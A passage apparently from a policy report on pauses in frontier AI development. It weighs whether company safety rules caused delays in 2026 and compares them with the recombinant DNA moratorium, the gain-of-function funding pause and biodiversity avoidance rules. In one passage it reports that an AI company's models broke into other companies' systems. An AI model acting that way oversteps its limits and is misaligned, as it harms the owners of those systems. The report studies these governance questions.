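| Scaling despite stated doubts | Anthropic releases Fable 5 (June), then Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (November) | Access to Mythos 5.2 for most customers | No known end date |
| Scaling despite stated doubts | OpenAI releases Astra (September) | Advanced cyber use for most customers | No known end date |
| Scaling despite stated doubts | Google releases Gemini 4 models (October and November) | Nothing known | Not applicable |

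Some of these decisions fit more than one group. For example, OpenAI followed its framework in releasing Astra but also warned that more capable models could cause more serious failures of alignment and control. Anthropic's hold on general release may partly follow from its policy on safeguards, though Amodei presented it as the company's own decision.

The only two decisions that an earlier rule seems to have required were both OpenAI's, and both came under its Preparedness Framework.

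### Why the cases cannot show what rules achieve

OpenAI had a rule and held Astra back, but it might have done so without the rule, because the Hugging Face attack had just exposed weaknesses in its research systems. Anthropic had no duty to pause, but it stopped some of its training for several weeks after its models broke into other companies' systems. That suggests an incident can be enough to make a company stop, at least for a while. Google's conduct suggests that an incident isn't always enough, although Google's incidents may have been less serious.

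A pause that follows a serious attack is weak evidence that a company's rule is effective. Suppose, hypothetically, that a company with an effective rule would pause 95% of the time once the trigger occurs, and a company whose rule is only for show would still pause 80% of the time after such an attack. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should, after seeing the company pause, put the chance that its rule is effective at about 54%. If there had been no attack, and a company with a rule for show would have paused only 10% of the time, the same pause should raise that chance to about 90%.

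The most informative case would therefore be a company that stopped because its rule required it to, with no recent incident and a strong commercial reason to continue. No decision in the table clearly fits. The nearest example is from 2025, when doubts about Claude Opus 4 led Anthropic to apply stricter safeguards, which did not require a halt.

A dozen decisions by four companies are too few for a reliable comparison. They were also not independent, because several were responses to the same attack and each company was watching the others. The companies supplied most of the evidence, and they have more reason to publicise a costly delay than a decision to go ahead after staff objected. A company waiting for a late data centre could call the wait a pause, and outsiders might not find out the real reason.

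The cases don't prove that rules were useless either, because rules may have had effects that the table misses. OpenAI had to assess Astra against the Critical level because its framework contained one. Without the framework, it might never have run the tests that raised the alarm. A rule might also have led a company to drop a project before outsiders heard of it.

If embedded evaluators recorded the planned start date and purpose of each training run before any delay, they could check whether Anthropic's pretraining run had been due to start in November. They could then distinguish a pause from a missed deadline, although they still could not know what Anthropic would have done without its policy.

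### What the delays cost

Sceptics argue that delays this short did the companies little harm. Most of OpenAI's lasted days or weeks, during which it kept training on a smaller scale, and Lifland estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay would slow its progress towards dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. Investors did not seem worried. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's essay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

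The share price is weak evidence, because investors could already have read about the delay in the prospectus. They may also have been reacting to other news, or to the possibility of a law that would slow Anthropic's rivals too.

The companies reply that they lost ground. OpenAI wrote in August that stricter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that both companies have acknowledged that slowing down hurts them competitively. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close; it would be almost half of a three-month lead.

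Rivals did advance in the meantime. Google says that Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, ranks first on an index of coding agents. Freedom Bunker reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model published on 4 November, scored within 0.6 points of Astra on another index. In October, Anthropic said that another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws, eight months after Anthropic first had such a model and four months after its general release.

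The delays didn't necessarily cause these gains, because the rivals were improving anyway. Holding back a release may even slow rivals that learn by copying. How much a delay hurts a company also depends on what it is trying to protect. Six weeks without pretraining can postpone a new product by six weeks while other training keeps capabilities rising at nearly the same rate, so Amodei and Lifland could both be right.

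If the sceptics are right that six weeks cost a leading developer almost nothing, Anthropic deserves little credit for waiting, and competition is a poor excuse for not doing the same. Governments could require similar delays without much harming the industry, though they would gain very little time. If Amodei is right about the cost, his company made a real sacrifice, and its rivals are less likely to copy it voluntarily.

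## Moratoriums and avoidance rules in biology and environmental law

The delays of 2026 are too recent to show how long developers will keep to a burdensome rule, but biology and environmental law have older cases. Biologists put off certain gene-splicing experiments in 1974, the US government stopped funding some virus research in 2014, and many countries require builders to try to avoid harming wildlife before they offer to compensate for the harm. The two biological deferrals largely held until new rules replaced them, but builders often skip trying to avoid harm and go straight to compensation.

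### Recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different organisms. In 1973, two biologists who had chaired a conference on the subject warned the US National Academy of Sciences that such molecules "may prove hazardous to laboratory workers and to the public", according to Invention & Technology's *The DNA Dilemma*. The academy asked the biochemist Paul Berg to lead a panel. Its members included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed a way of copying spliced genes in bacteria. Biologists feared that a harmless microbe given new genes might resist antibiotics, make toxins or cause cancer.

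Berg's group met in April 1974. In an open letter published in *Science* on 26 July, they asked scientists to postpone the research until an international conference had assessed the hazards and someone had worked out how to contain them. Many scientists protested, but everyone complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Berg and Singer (1995) give the same account in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, though they organised the conference and had an interest in its reputation.

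The conference met at Asilomar, California, from 24 to 26 February 1975, seven months after the letter. Time's *Doomsday* puts attendance at 134 scientists, 18 reporters and a few lawyers, who lectured the scientists on their legal responsibilities if an accident happened. The participants had little data, but they concluded, over the objections of some prominent members, that the research should go ahead under strict guidelines. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued the guidelines in 1976, banning some experiments and requiring physical and biological containment for others. Officials relaxed the guidelines as evidence accumulated, and by 1995 most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated.

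Several factors help explain why the voluntary moratorium succeeded. Some of the people who asked for it had the most to gain from the experiments. It covered only certain experiments, so laboratories could do other work in the meantime, and it would last only until a conference that the organisers could arrange themselves. *Trust in Science*, an article on gene editing, also quotes Berg's recollection that researchers "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". Congress passed no restrictive law, so the researchers' restraint may also have served their own interests.

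Some biologists thought the precautions were too burdensome. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* quotes Francis Black of Yale, who told an earlier meeting at Asilomar that safety measures would reduce the number of grants and delay the control of cancer, and that "it behooves us to accept some risk". AI developers today make much the same argument, that caution would delay cures. The moratorium probably delayed medicine very little. Berg and Singer write that useful products took longer than expected because the experiments were harder than anyone had thought, and that the number of products began to rise steadily only in the mid-1980s.

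The danger also turned out to be minimal or nonexistent. After millions of experiments, Berg and Singer knew of no documented hazard to public health. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that scientists can agree to wait, but it provides no evidence that waiting prevents a disaster. The moratorium was not necessarily a mistake, since nobody in 1974 had the data to rule the danger out. Much of the reassurance came later, from contained experiments. This history favours letting some contained research continue during an AI pause, if the containment works.

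### The pause on gain-of-function research

In virology, gain-of-function research usually means changing a virus so that it spreads more easily or causes worse disease. In late 2011, a US advisory board reviewed two unpublished papers by researchers who had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it. In January 2012, the lead researchers and 37 colleagues agreed to stop such work for 60 days. They extended the pause repeatedly and ended it after a year, when US health officials had nearly finished a framework for deciding which H5N1 experiments to fund (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens with Enhanced Pandemic Potential*).

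The government's own pause came two years later, after accidents at its leading laboratories. Staff had shipped live anthrax by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox, and contaminated a mild flu virus with H5N1. None of these accidents involved a deliberately enhanced virus, but on 17 October 2014 the White House stopped new funding for projects that might reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible among them through the air. The administration also called for a pause in relevant research it was already funding, according to *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis that NIH commissioned.

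The head of a funding agency could exempt a project that was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security". Epstein stresses the word "urgently". Necessary research that could be delayed did not qualify, which makes this exemption stricter than most last-resort conditions.

The pause had no set end date and was to last until the government adopted a new policy. That took more than three years and involved two symposia, a contractor's risk-benefit study, and recommendations from the advisory board. The White House published guidance in January 2017, and the Department of Health and Human Services lifted the pause on its own funding that December. Other departments never set up the required reviews, so the pause formally continued to apply to them.

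The new government policy covered any enhanced pathogen that was likely to be highly virulent and highly transmissible in people, whatever virus the researchers started from. A project had to meet eight criteria. One was a last-resort condition, which required that there be no "feasible, equally efficacious alternative methods to address the same question" with less risk.

The 2013 H5N1 framework required only that no feasible, less risky alternative exist. In 2016, the advisory board added that an alternative had to be "equally efficacious" to count. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dangerous experiment has an 80% chance of answering a question and a safe one has a 75% chance. The safe experiment is not equally efficacious, so the criterion allows the dangerous one, however large the difference in risk. A separate criterion required the benefits to justify the risks, but it did not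 require a comparison of the two experiments.

Evans (2018) argues in *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy* that the criterion leaves out experiments that would promote the same values in another way. If the question is which mutations let H5N1 spread between mammals, there may be no good substitute for making the mutations. If the aim is to protect people from flu, vaccine research might work just as well. AI developers could get around a last-resort rule in the same way, by defining their aims narrowly.

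Reviewers were fairly strict with the few projects that reached them. In the seven years after the pause, the health department reviewed four proposals under the policy. It approved two that the pause had frozen, after changes to reduce the risks and increase the benefits. It funded only the less dangerous parts of the third and rejected the fourth. But in a survey of biosafety staff that Epstein cites, 63 of 361 respondents said their institutions did research that might create such enhanced pathogens. Either many of them misunderstood the definition or most of the research went unreviewed.

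Research could escape review in several ways. The advisory board had listed disease surveillance and vaccine production as work that would not usually need review, and the White House exempted both outright. Anthropic's exemption of safety work from its waiting period carries a similar risk. NIH also decided which grants the rules covered. It concluded that neither the pause nor the later policy applied to bat coronavirus research it funded at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, but told the researchers to stop and report if a modified virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. Epstein thinks NIH was entitled to make that judgement, but NIH was deciding whether research it funded was dangerous enough to review.

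### How often builders avoid harm

Under the mitigation hierarchy, builders should try to avoid harm before offsetting it, for example by restoring habitat elsewhere. Nobody has a reliable count of how often they avoid it, because a company that drops a damaging plan early may never file an application. The available studies cover refused applications, whether builders considered alternatives, and what the offsets achieved.

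Refusals are rare under the US Endangered Species Act, which requires federal agencies to consult wildlife officials about projects that could affect a protected species. Malcom and Li (2015), in *Data contradict common perceptions about a controversial provision of the US Endangered Species Act*, analysed how the Fish and Wildlife Service ran these consultations. None of the 88,290 consultations between January 2008 and April 2015 led officials to stop or extensively alter a project, according to Mongabay's *Researchers just proved that attacks on the Endangered Species Act are not based on reality* (2015). Endangered Species Law and Policy's *Widely divergent views of section 7 consultation described in PNAS articles* reports that the service found a threat to a species' survival in only two. An earlier tally, which Common Dreams (2015) relays from The Guardian, had 350 such findings in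 73,560 consultations. The rate therefore fell from about one in 210 to one in 44,000.

Li wondered why the service had "virtually ceased" to find threats. Officials may have been carelessly approving harmful projects, or informal talks may have led planners to change those projects before submitting them. Suppose that 300 planners each have a harmful project in mind and officials refuse only one. The record would contain one refusal whether officials had talked the other 299 planners out of their projects or carelessly approved them. A future AI regulator with few refusals would be just as hard to judge, unless it kept a record of what developers had proposed in private and then changed.

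Studies of individual decisions are less ambiguous. *Avoiding impacts on biodiversity through strengthening the first stage of the mitigation hierarchy* (Phalan, Hayes and colleagues, 2017) cites a review of 11 projects that affected protected sites in Europe. The law required an assessment of alternative locations, but only three projects had one, and few if any made a robust case that the public interest overrode the harm. In Australia, an official review by Graeme Samuel found that developers were not applying the required order, and that offsets were "too often used as a default measure not as a last resort" (quoted in NELA's *Position Paper Biodiversity Offsets*). Villarroya, Barros and Kiesecker (2014) surveyed Latin American policies and found that only two of the offset frameworks they reviewed, those of Colombia and Peru, explicitly required avoidance.

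Timing explains part of the failure. *Great Apes and Biodiversity Offset Projects in Africa* compares projects that threatened chimpanzees and other apes. In two of them, developers planned protective measures only after they had chosen a dam site or built much of the infrastructure. In two others, developers considered avoidance earlier, and one rerouted a pipeline around the centre of a forest at considerable cost. Phalan and colleagues also recommend considering alternatives before a developer has settled on a site and a technology. For AI, that means considering them before a company buys the computing power for a particular model.

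Offsets often fail to make up for the damage. Zu Ermgassen, Baker and colleagues (2019), in *The ecological outcomes of biodiversity offsets under “no net loss” policies*, searched 15,715 articles and found only 32 studies, from five countries, that reported outcomes. About a third of the policies and individual offsets achieved no net loss, mostly in wetlands. None of the four forest studies found success, nor did any of the six studies of offsets that protect existing habitat instead of creating or restoring it. Reported compliance ranged from 4% to 75%, although the studies defined it differently.

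Even the successes are doubtful, because many studies measured the area of habitat but not its quality, and only one used a robust estimate of what would have happened without the policy. In Florida, wetland banks restored about 58,600 hectares between 2001 and 2011, but the state still lost a net 5,600 hectares a year. One likely reason is that the federal law doesn't cover every wetland. An AI pause that covered only pretraining would similarly leave out other ways of scaling capabilities.

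More recent studies have reached similar conclusions. *Local conditions and policy design determine whether ecological compensation can achieve No Net Loss goals* found that none of the four countries' policies it examined met that goal. In *A pragmatic framework for local operationalisation of national-level biodiversity impact mitigation commitments*, Atkins, Duffus and colleagues checked the plans for about 1,500 homes near Oxford. The developer had promised the 10% gain in biodiversity that English law requires. They calculated that the site would instead have an 18% loss, because much of the promised habitat was unlikely to be feasible there. They add that rules usually require each step only "to the extent feasible" and let the developer decide what is feasible.

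### Which conditions AI development shares

The cases differ in five ways that probably affected how well the rules held. There are too few cases to tell how much each difference mattered.

| Condition | Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Gain-of-function pause, 2014–17 | Biodiversity rules | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few actors | A small research field | Few projects under review | Very many builders | A handful of companies |
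| Public funding to withdraw | Common | Yes; this was how the pause worked | Uncommon for private projects | Mostly absent |
| Clear object | Certain experiments | Three kinds of virus, but a predicted effect | "Where feasible" | Clear for a training run, unclear for a capability |
| Stated end | A planned conference | Adoption of a new policy | None; the duty is permanent | Varies between proposals |
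| Commercial rivalry | Little at first | Little | Strong | Very strong |

Like the research discussed at Asilomar, AI development involves few actors, and the main companies have far fewer leaders than Asilomar had attendees. But Berg's panel included people who ran the laboratories and could stop their own experiments immediately. Most of the AI employees who called in July 2026 for tools to slow development could not stop their companies' training runs. A pause would also have to include Chinese developers or be short.

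Public funding is the condition AI most obviously lacks, because frontier developers raise their money from investors and customers. The White House needed no new law to pause some virus research in 2014 because it could stop funding the work. But the pause and later policies applied only to federally funded research, and Epstein writes that covering privately funded virus research would take new legislation or new regulations under an existing law. Governments control some other things that developers need, such as export licences, but withholding those would affect far more than one kind of experiment.

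A training run is at least as easy to define as an experiment, since it has a start date and uses a measurable amount of computing power. Predicting what the model will be able to do is much harder. Virologists raised the same objection to rules about what an experiment was "reasonably anticipated" to produce, arguing that nobody would need to do the experiment if they already knew. Epstein replies that it makes no sense to finish a project to learn whether to start it. He is right, and the reply applies to pretraining too. But AI developers have no equivalent of the short list of known dangerous viruses that virologists could start from.

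The biological pauses all ended when somebody adopted rules for resuming the research, and none required proof that it was safe. People can organise a conference or write a policy, even if it takes three years instead of 60 days, but they can't set a date for solving the problem of controlling superintelligence. So these cases support a deferral that gives governments time to write rules more than they support a moratorium that lasts until scientists agree AI is safe.

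Commercial rivalry makes AI resemble construction more than biology. A virologist who lost a grant in 2014 might fall behind other laboratories, but few companies stood to lose a market. In construction, when one company holds back, another can take its place. Phalan and colleagues describe how Sakhalin Energy planned its work in Russia's Far East to avoid harming grey whales, but Exxon then planned seismic surveys in the same area. They warn that even cancelling a project may only move the damage elsewhere, because the demand for minerals or energy remains. Similarly, if an AI developer holds back a model, its customers can easily turn to a rival.

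*The global extent of biodiversity offset implementation under no net loss policies* (2018) found that 99.7% of offset projects arose from regulation rather than the safeguards lenders attach to loans. Law therefore did more than voluntary standards to make companies act, but the figure counts offsets and doesn't measure how much harm companies avoided. An AI regulator would have one advantage over environmental regulators because it could monitor every frontier developer closely, while no planning authority can do that with every builder.
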